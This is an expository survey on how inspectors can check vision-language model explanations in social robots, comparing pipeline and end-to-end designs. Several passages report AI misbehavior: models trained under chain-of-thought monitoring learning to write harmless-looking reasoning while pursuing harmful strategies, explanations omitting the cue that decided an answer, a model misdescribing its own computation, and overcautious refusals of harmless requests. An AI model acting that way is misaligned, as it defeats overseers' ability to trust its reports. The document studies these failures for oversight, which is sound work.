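The researchers first reproduced the usual result. When a hint had changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention it. They then replaced these explanations with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the explanations had often affected the answer even though they left out the hint.

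The models also wrote many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. Writing more explanations barely raised the chance that these models would mention hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares.

Some of this increase comes simply from sampling more explanations. If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. The inspector has only one explanation from the incident, and it probably left the cue out. Still, having the model explain the same frame 16 times takes little compute and may suggest cues to test.

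Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. An inspector could adapt their method to the lounge. Let X be a picture in which the woman looks at the tray, and T the reasoning the model writes about it. Let X′ be the same picture with her eyes on the door, and T′ the reasoning for that. If p is the probability that the model then chooses "approach", the two effects are

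direct effect = p(X′, T) − p(X, T)

indirect effect = p(X, T′) − p(X, T)

Suppose p(X, T) is 0.90. If changing only the picture lowers it to 0.40, and changing only the reasoning lowers it to 0.80, the direct effect is −0.50 and the indirect effect is −0.10. Most of her gaze's influence would then bypass the text. In a strict pipeline, where T is the caption, the direct effect is always zero.

In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, hints often influenced answers both ways, in proportions that varied by model and type of hint. The method requires a model that can continue from text the inspector supplies and output its probabilities, which a commercial service may not allow. The combinations are also unnatural, since the text may contradict the picture.

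Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Both sides still recommend checking written reasoning with other methods. In the lounge incident, an explanation that leaves out the deciding cue can lead the developer to repair the wrong thing, so it makes little practical difference whether the explanation is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

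Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chain of thought, and 21.7% did this. Among papers on autonomous robots, 14 of 37 did.

Barez and colleagues still recommend reading chains of thought to monitor models. However, they cite an experiment in which models trained under such monitoring learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies.

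### How models and people explain social scenes

*SOCIAL GENOME* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares models' explanations of social interactions with people's explanations. Its 1,486 multiple-choice questions cover 272 one-minute videos. For each question, a person wrote the evidence for their answer step by step and marked whether each step came from something visible, the words spoken, or the tone of voice. They also marked steps that used background knowledge, such as recognizing a raised arm as a high five.

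The human explanations contain 5,777 steps. People cited something visible in 44% of them, words in 27% and a tone of voice in 17%. About half of the steps use background knowledge, often to interpret one of these cues. People answered 85.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 74.4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 71.0% for GPT-4o, the two best of the seven models tested, all of which are now old.

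The models' explanations had more steps than people's but included fewer of the cues that people cited. In one example, a person based part of their answer on someone's brief lip movement, which neither of the two models' explanations shown mentioned. People also tended to combine small cues into an intermediate conclusion and then build on it, while models more often listed cues without combining them.

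Some models received no sound but still cited it as evidence. LongVA, for example, described a woman's face as dissatisfied and then cited her "tone suggesting frustration". It had no audio, so this step can't be a faithful account of its evidence, and a tester can establish that without planting a cue. An inspector could check the lounge robot's explanations the same way, by looking for details that its sensors couldn't have picked up.

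Otherwise, *SOCIAL GENOME* measures how closely a model's explanation resembles one person's, rather than how faithful it is to the model's own reasoning. A model that relied on other valid cues and reported them accurately would score low. Mathur and colleagues also acknowledge that people's explanations may not fully capture why they reached a conclusion.

### Asking the model about the picture

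The inspector can show the model the logged frame again and ask where the woman is looking. This takes seconds and needs no special access. If the model repeatedly answers "at the door", it can tell from the picture where she is looking, and the error is probably in how it reached the verdict. If it answers "at the robot", misperception is the more likely cause. Neither answer proves what influenced the original verdict, because each comes from a new run with a different question.

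Asking the model why it approached her is less useful. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. An analysis of its internal computation found that it partly relied on stored patterns for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but did not mention the stored patterns.

The inspector should also avoid leading questions. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) examines how accompanying text can make a model's answer depart from what the picture shows, and tests a procedure in which the model first interprets the picture without that text. Likewise, the inspector should ask a neutral question about the woman's gaze before mentioning the complaint or the robot's verdict.

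### Maps and probes

An attribution map marks which regions of an image influenced the answer. One way to make such a map is to cover one square s at a time and measure how much the log probability of the verdict falls:

A(s) = log P(approach | X) − log P(approach | X with s covered)

For an image of 576 squares, this takes 576 extra runs. Other maps use the model's attention weights or its gradients, with gradients measuring how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the input. These maps need far fewer runs but require access to the model's internals.

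A map could show that the verdict depended on the woman and hardly at all on the pair, but not what about her mattered. In the earlier 336-pixel example, her face is barely wider than one square, so the map couldn't separate her eyes from the direction of her head. Attention maps are also easy to overinterpret. *SPD-Faith Bench* illustrates how a model can attend to the right region and still explain it wrongly, and Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that attributions may themselves be unfaithful.

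A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. For example, they could train one to predict from the vision encoder's output whether someone is looking at the robot or at the door. If the probe works on new photographs, the encoder has kept that information, and if no probe works, the encoder may have lost it. This helps researchers tell failures of vision from failures of judgment, as a caption does in a pipeline, but it requires labeled photographs and access to the model's internals. The photographs must include people whose heads and eyes point in different directions, or the probe may learn to rely on head direction alone.

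A successful probe doesn't show that the model used the information. To test whether it did, researchers can replace some internal vectors with those from another picture and check whether the verdict changes. Barez and colleagues caution that such interventions may change more than intended and that the most precise methods are hard to apply to large models. This would be a lot of work to investigate a single complaint about a drinks robot, but a developer with thousands of robots might find it worthwhile.

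### Rerunning the model on changed pictures

The most direct test is to change the picture and rerun the model. The inspector could blur the woman's eyes, redraw them so that she looks at the tray, or turn her whole body toward the window. As with an edited caption, if the verdict usually changes over repeated runs, the edit affected it, regardless of the written reasoning.

Image editors often change more than they should. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* measured how this affects Qwen3.5-9B's answers, using 500 pictures. When the model reasoned before answering, its top answer changed in 13.8% of cases after the editor removed an object, and in 8.0% after the editor redrew the picture without removing anything. The inspector therefore needs a control picture that has gone through the same editor with the woman's eyes unchanged.

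Someone also has to check each edit. Even after automatic checks had rejected most candidates, people judged only 124 of 141 sampled edits and their descriptions correct. A face with blurred eyes also looks odd, and the model may react to that. Blurring a patch of the same size elsewhere on the woman would partly control for this.

Restaging the scene avoids the editor. A colleague could sit in the armchair, keep her head still, and look in turn at the robot, the tray and the door while the robot's camera takes pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested gaze this way with objects on a table. They preferred real photographs partly because synthetic ones may contain statistical patterns that people can't see but models can use. Restaging needs only a volunteer and perhaps an hour. It shows how the model responds to gaze in that room, though a different person in different light may not reproduce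 the original error.

These picture tests cover only the changes the inspector thinks to make. A program can delete each phrase of a caption in turn, but a picture contains far more that could matter, including the woman's clothes, the light and the angle of her chair.

### The same complaint under each design

The table compares what an inspector could learn about the robot's approach to the woman, given a strict pipeline, the four caption tests described earlier, and a log that includes the camera frame.

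| Question | Caption-then-reason pipeline | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| What information about her gaze could affect the verdict? | Only what the caption conveys | Unclear, though questions and probes give partial evidence |
| Did her gaze decide the verdict? | Change one phrase to test the reported gaze | Edit or restage the picture, with controls |
| Could a detail missing from the text have mattered? | Only by influencing the caption's wording | Yes, and the inspector has to guess which one |
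| Which part needs repair? | Usually clear from comparing the caption with the footage and rerunning the reasoner | Hard to tell without access to the model's internals |
| Would the robot have waited if her eyes had been elsewhere? | Run a new picture through both models | Run a new picture through the model |
| Why did the vision model misread her eyes? | Not clear from the caption | Not clear from the written reasoning |

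The pipeline has the clearest advantage when the caption contains a false statement that the inspector can correct. If the caption leaves out her gaze, the best test for both designs is a set of photographs that differ only in where she is looking, because they show whether the robot responds to her gaze at all.

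## Designs that combine description and direct vision

Developers can combine the two designs. In a pipeline, the reasoner can trigger another look at the scene when the caption lacks a detail it needs, and an end-to-end model can write a description before it judges. Simple detectors can determine when a multimodal model examines the video, and a language model can send signals back to its vision encoder. Each combination affects which norm-relevant cues inform the judgment and how much of that judgment a person can check.

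### A reasoner that asks for another look

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot tidying a desk to explain why a single description may not be enough. Someone has left a carefully built Lego sports car on the desk. Putting loose bricks away is part of tidying, but taking this car apart would be wrong. The words "a toy car made of Lego" could describe either an elaborate model or a few bricks that a toddler stuck together.

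In one system, a language model receives a list of the objects on a desk and writes questions about them. For a toy car, it might ask whether the car is fully assembled. The robot takes close-up pictures, and a VLM uses them to answer each question with "yes", "no" or "unknown". The language model then decides what to do with each object based on the text answers, without receiving the pictures.

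Kwon and colleagues tested this on 308 questions about 70 untidy surfaces. The full system did 27.7% better than a version that asked no questions, 6% better than one that asked questions but took no close-ups, and 5% better than one that asked plain factual questions. The 12.9% improvement that the paper reports is the average of these three. Only the first difference was statistically significant, so the evidence for asking questions is much stronger than the evidence for taking close-ups. In a trial on a real robot, the average gain was 15%, but the trial had only 11 objects.

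In the terms of information theory, if C is the first caption and A the later answers, the reasoner's information about the correct judgment Y is

I(Y;C,A) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;A|C)

The last term can't be negative, so an ideal reasoner never does worse by asking. If the VLM answers from the original picture, it can recover only details that the caption left out. A new close-up may show details too fine for the original to capture.

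In the lounge, a reasoner that receives the text "her head is turned toward the robot" could query a VLM about whether the woman is looking at the robot. This helps if the captioner detected her gaze but left it out. But a VLM that follows the head instead of the eyes would answer "yes" even if she were looking elsewhere, which would give the reasoner false information about her gaze where it previously had none.

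The reasoner's questions also depend on which objects the caption mentions. Kwon and colleagues gave their language model a correct list of the objects on each surface, which a real captioner might not produce. If the caption of the lounge leaves out the full glass behind the armchair, nothing prompts the reasoner to generate a question about it.

Close-ups of people are harder to take than close-ups of Lego cars. The robot is still deciding whether to drive up to the woman, so it would have to zoom in on her eyes from where it stands. One round of questions and answers would also roughly double the estimated 4.8 seconds that a plain pipeline takes.

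Logging the questions helps an inspector see what the reasoner failed to ask. If the robot blocked the woman's view and the reasoner never asked where she was looking, the developer can change the reasoner's prompt. An "unknown" in the log shows that the reasoner went ahead without that information. Replaying a decision is more complicated, however, because changing one answer may lead the reasoner to ask a new question that isn't in the log. The inspector then needs the stored pictures and the same VLM to answer it.

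### Perception, situation and norm in one answer

A developer can also have an end-to-end model write out the steps between seeing and judging. In *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the prompt tells a VLM to answer in three labeled parts. Under "Perception" it describes only what is visible, such as actions, objects, postures, facial expressions and how people are arranged, without guessing at anyone's intentions. Under "Situation" it works out what is going on. Under "Norm" it uses social conventions to choose an answer. For the lounge, the result might look like this invented example:

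> Perception: A woman sits in an armchair with her head turned toward the robot. Her hands are empty. Situation: She is alone and has noticed the robot. Norm: A guest without a drink should be offered one, so the robot should approach her.

The model writes all three parts in one pass, with the image still in its input. The first part looks just like a caption, but it does not restrict the verdict to what it describes, as a caption would. The prompt includes an instruction to build the situation "using ONLY the perceptual evidence from Stage 1", but nothing in the model enforces this.

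Park and colleagues report average gains of 4.6% to 5.9%. The table shows accuracy for some of their models on two of the tests. VAGUE is Nam and colleagues' test of ambiguous remarks, and MoMentS consists of questions about what people in video clips believe, intend or feel.

| Model | VAGUE, direct answer | VAGUE, three stages | MoMentS, direct answer | MoMentS, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
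| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 67.4% | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 67.6% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.1% | 77.4% | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.5% | 44.4% | 49.0% | 41.2% |

The gains on VAGUE are fairly consistent, averaging about 5.5 points across the nine models in the paper's main comparison. On MoMentS, the same models gain an average of only about 0.9 points over answering directly, and three get worse. Ordinary chain of thought does worse there, lowering the scores of seven of the nine models. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can judge what an onlooker such as a robot should do, so both provide only indirect evidence about norm recognition.

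What the model writes first seems to affect its answers a good deal. Park and colleagues also tried an older method in which the model begins by listing the objects in the picture with their attributes and relationships. This lowered the VAGUE score of all nine models by 4 to 13 points, even though they still had the image. An inventory of the lounge could do similar harm, since the model's reasoning would then be mostly about furniture.

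Park and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with the stages added one at a time. On VAGUE, its accuracy rose from 61.6% with a direct answer to 63.5% with Perception, 65.5% with Situation added, and 67.4% with all three stages. On MoMentS, it fell from 70.7% to 68.5% and then 66.4%, before rising to 72.3% with all three. They attribute the drop to noisier descriptions of video frames, which they say mislead the model until it also considers norms. This is possible, but MoMentS has only 325 questions, and the model got only about five more right with all three stages than with a direct answer.

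A safety test of GPT-4o gives some further support for the middle stage. Removing the Situation stage raised the model's refusals of harmless requests about pictures from 22.4% to 28.1%, while its compliance with harmful requests hardly changed. A model that goes straight from what it sees to a norm may become overcautious, like a robot that avoids everyone in the lounge.

#### How accurate the perception text is

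Park and colleagues checked the Perception text in 200 answers per model and test. They used GPT-5.2 to split each text into claims and compare them with the picture. Among the claims that received a clear verdict, GPT-5.2 rated 88% to 92% correct. An object detector, which could check only things it could locate, confirmed 72% to 86% of the phrases it received.

These rates are for single claims, and a whole description is less likely to be correct. GPT-4o made about 6.7 claims per picture on VAGUE, and 91.9% of them passed. If errors were independent, only about 57% of the descriptions would be entirely correct (0.919^6.7). Some of the failures are probably GPT-5.2's mistakes rather than GPT-4o's. Park and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the text matches the picture. An accurate description may still have had no effect on the verdict, and they acknowledge that the model may write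 the stages as justifications after the fact.

Crowdworkers preferred the staged explanations to ordinary chains of thought in 61.8% of comparisons and rated them more coherent. An inspector would probably find them easier to read too. The inspector can also see whether the stated reasoning goes wrong in the description, the situation or the norm, though that error may not be the one that misled the robot.

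#### Training on the three stages

Park and colleagues also trained two small VLMs on staged answers written by GPT-5.2. A program rejected answers that had words such as "wants", "believes" or "trying to" in the Perception part, or that had other defects. About a fifth of the first attempts for VAGUE failed, and such words caused over half of all first-attempt rejections. A pipeline's developer could use the same filter to keep judgments out of captions, but it would not check whether a description such as "looking at the robot" was true.

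After the training, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 43.1% on VAGUE, up from 38.5%, without any instruction to reason in stages. This makes its judgments harder to inspect, because a model that no longer writes the stages leaves no description to check. The training examples are also a concern, because GPT-5.2 received the correct answer beforehand and had to write a description that led to it. A model trained on such examples may learn to describe whatever supports its verdict.

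### Detectors that choose when the model looks

Both designs have trouble with short glances, because a robot can't run a large model on every frame. One solution is to run a small, fast program on the video continuously and call the large model only when someone reacts. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot, a trash barrel on wheels in a university café, has to tell people who want to throw something away from those who want to be left alone.

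For five days, a researcher posing as a student in a corner of the café steered the robot with a joystick, using only its cameras and microphones. The robot made 106 approaches and met 174 people. To record unwelcoming reactions as well as friendly ones, the researcher also drove it up to people who were busy, sometimes from behind or in the middle of a conversation. In 42 of the approaches someone threw trash into the barrel, and in the other 64 the robot withdrew. Bu and colleagues ran the automatic system afterward on recordings of 30 of these encounters, so it never controlled the robot.

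#### Triggers for gaze and distance

The fast program tracks points on each person's body. It calls the VLM when someone's head movement suggests a glance, or when the robot comes within 1.2 meters of a person who hasn't reacted. Otherwise the robot keeps "probing", meaning it carries on and waits for a clearer sign.

On the 30 recordings, gaze triggered 112 calls and distance triggered 17, for a total of 129. Checking every visible person every two seconds would have taken 487 calls, or 3.8 times as many, though Bu and colleagues describe the saving as an order of magnitude. Each call involves at least seven prompts to the VLM, so the system still needs a lot of computing.

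The full detector also timed its calls to the VLM better than a simpler program that used only distance. It called the VLM at the right moment for 43 of the 53 people who interacted with the robot, compared with 18 for the simpler program. The two picked out the main person about equally often, the full detector in 26 of the 30 recordings and the simpler program in 27.

The gaze trigger mostly measures head movement. It calculates how quickly the ears, nose and eyes move relative to one another, because turning the head changes the distances between them more clearly than moving the eyes does. It would therefore miss the glance of the woman in the armchair if she kept her head still and looked from the door to the tray. The robot would keep moving toward her until it was 1.2 meters away, and by then it might already be blocking her view.

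People give such a robot some margin for error. Bu and colleagues noticed that when the robot ignored people, they tended to repeat their signals more clearly, for example with a second dismissive look.

#### From five analyses to an action

After a trigger, the VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives a short clip with a colored box around the person. It writes five separate analyses of that person's body language and notes when each piece of evidence occurs. The researchers compared two ways of combining the analyses into one log.

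In the self-consistency version, the model takes a vote and keeps behaviors that at least four of the five analyses mention. It also measures how far the analyses disagree about whether the person wants to interact:

u = 1 − n/5

Here n is the number of analyses that support the most common answer. A split of three to two gives u = 0.4. If u is above a set threshold, the robot keeps probing.

In the self-critique version, the model lists the contradictions between the analyses, checks each against the video, and writes a log of what it could confirm. It keeps probing if important points remain unclear. In both versions, a final prompt turns the log into one of three actions: approach, leave or keep probing. The table shows the results for 108 gaze-triggered calls.

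| | Self-consistency | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Log correct | 65 (60%) | 65 (60%) |
| Action correct | 80 (74%) | 79 (73%) |
| Kept probing because of high uncertainty | 22 | 11 |
| Of these, probing was appropriate | 10 | 5 |
| Invented behaviors in the logs | 1 | 5 |

For the 17 calls that distance triggered, both versions were right 14 times. Voting filters out most invented behavior, but it also discards a brief glance that appears in only one analysis. Self-critique can keep the glance if the video shows it.

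The actions were correct more often than the logs. With self-consistency, at least 15 of the 80 correct actions must have followed an incorrect log. Bu and colleagues observed that the five analyses could differ in details and still reach the same conclusion about what the person wanted. This helps the robot behave well, but anyone inspecting the logs has more reason to worry, because four in ten are wrong about what happened and a sensible action does not show that its log is accurate.

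These percentages are rough. One expert, who had also helped label the recordings, judged all the results. The study doesn't compare the system with a simple baseline, such as a robot that always keeps probing, and it didn't measure whether the system would be fast enough in a café. All the recordings come from one robot in one place.

### Feedback from the language model to the vision encoder

In most VLMs, the vision encoder processes a picture once, before the language model starts working on it. If the encoder gives little weight to a person's eyes, the language model can't ask it to try again. Galatolo, Cumbal and colleagues (2026) add such a way back in *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots*. The model processes the picture twice:

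H = E(x)

H′ = E(x + r(z))

y = L(q, H, H′)

Here x is the picture as a grid of vectors, E is the vision encoder, L is the language model, q is the question and y is the answer. After a first pass through the language model, z is the set of the model's internal vectors at the visual token positions. A small added network r converts z into an adjustment to the picture, and the encoder processes the adjusted version. The language model then answers from the original and adjusted encodings. The additions amount to less than 3% of the model's parameters, and the original weights stay unchanged.

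Galatolo and colleagues tried this on three VLMs and three tasks. In one task, a simulated robot follows directions to a place, and the score is how far from the place it ends up. In another, the VLM describes a series of pictures of a robot at work, and a language model grades the description from 1 to 5. The third task is the closest to norm recognition. Ten volunteers were told to act as though they were in no hurry, somewhat rushed or very rushed, and then approached a robot at an information desk while someone else was talking to it. The VLM had to choose the right description of a single frame from four options, for instance that a person is waiting their turn or is about to interrupt.

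| Model | Remaining distance | Description score | Intention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.98 → 8.01 | 1.69 → 1.80 | 20.8% → 31.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 7.83 → 8.11 | 2.20 → 2.26 | 20.7% → 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7.79 → 7.53 | 2.26 → 2.32 | 34.0% → 37.0% |

Descriptions improved slightly for all three models, but navigation got worse for two of them. Galatolo and colleagues attribute the decline to badly formatted commands from Gemma and frequent refusals from LLaVA. Guessing would score 25% on intentions. Two of the models started below that, and LLaVA only reached it. Qwen gained 11 of the 376 questions, which could be due to chance. Gemma's gain of almost 11 points is more substantial, but its final score is still low.

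Other results raise doubts about why the method helps. When the researchers removed most of the added network from Qwen, its intention score was 37.5%, slightly higher than with the full version. The feedback also worked better with the picture before the question, although the researchers had expected the opposite. A language model computes the vectors for each position only from what comes earlier, so with the picture first, the vectors that go back to the encoder can't contain anything about the question. The second look therefore isn't directed at whatever the question concerns.

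The method could still recover a cue that was in the input picture but that the encoder gave too little weight, though it can't restore detail missing from the picture. The researchers shrank the pictures to a height of 360 pixels for both training and the intention test. Processing everything twice takes about three times as much computation. On a consumer graphics card, Qwen's speed fell from 4.2 pictures a second to 1.3, which may be enough for a robot that only has to decide when to approach.

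### Can the image still bypass the text?

In a strict pipeline, the image affects the verdict only through the caption. The table shows how far this is also true of the four combined designs.

| Design | What the final judgment receives | Can the image affect it outside the recorded text? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and close-ups | The object list and the answers | No |
| Perception, situation, norm | The image and the text written so far | Yes |
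| Café robot | The log, with a line on what the person wants | Not in the last step |
| Feedback to the encoder | The question and two encodings of the image | Yes |

The system by Kwon and colleagues is still a pipeline, so an inspector can see everything the reasoner received about the scene by reading the list, the questions and the answers.

A developer could keep the model from bypassing its own description in the three-stage method by splitting the method into two calls. The model would write the Perception text with the image, then judge in a new call that contained only that text. Park and colleagues didn't test this version. It might reduce accuracy less than one would expect, since most models in NormViz did better with a good description alone than with both the description and the picture. An inspector could also compare the model's verdicts with and without the image. If the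 model usually sends the robot to the woman when it has the image, but usually has it wait when it has only its own description, something that the description left out probably influenced the original verdict.

The café robot is harder to classify. The printed prompt for the final action contains only the log, so that step is strict. But the log ends with a line giving the person's overall intention, which comes from analyses that the model wrote with the video as input. That line nearly amounts to the verdict. If an inspector changes "glances at the robot" to "looks away" but keeps the line, the action will probably stay the same, even if the original judgment depended entirely on the glance. To test the glance's effect, the inspector would also have to delete the line and have the model infer the intention again from the listed behavior.

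In the self-consistency version, the printed voting prompt contains only the five analyses, so a developer who saves them has a complete record from that point on. The self-critique version uses the video again, which gives the images another way to influence the log. In both versions, the detectors affect the robot without any text, because when nothing triggers a call, the robot keeps probing and writes no log. To explain why it kept rolling toward the woman, an inspector would need the detector's measurements from those seconds.

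The feedback module adds a second hidden route to the one in every end-to-end model. The feedback loop carries vectors that a person can't read, although Galatolo and colleagues describe it as interpretable. An inspector with access to the model could switch the feedback off and rerun the logged frame. If the verdict changed, the inspector would know that the second look mattered, but not what the model had found in it.
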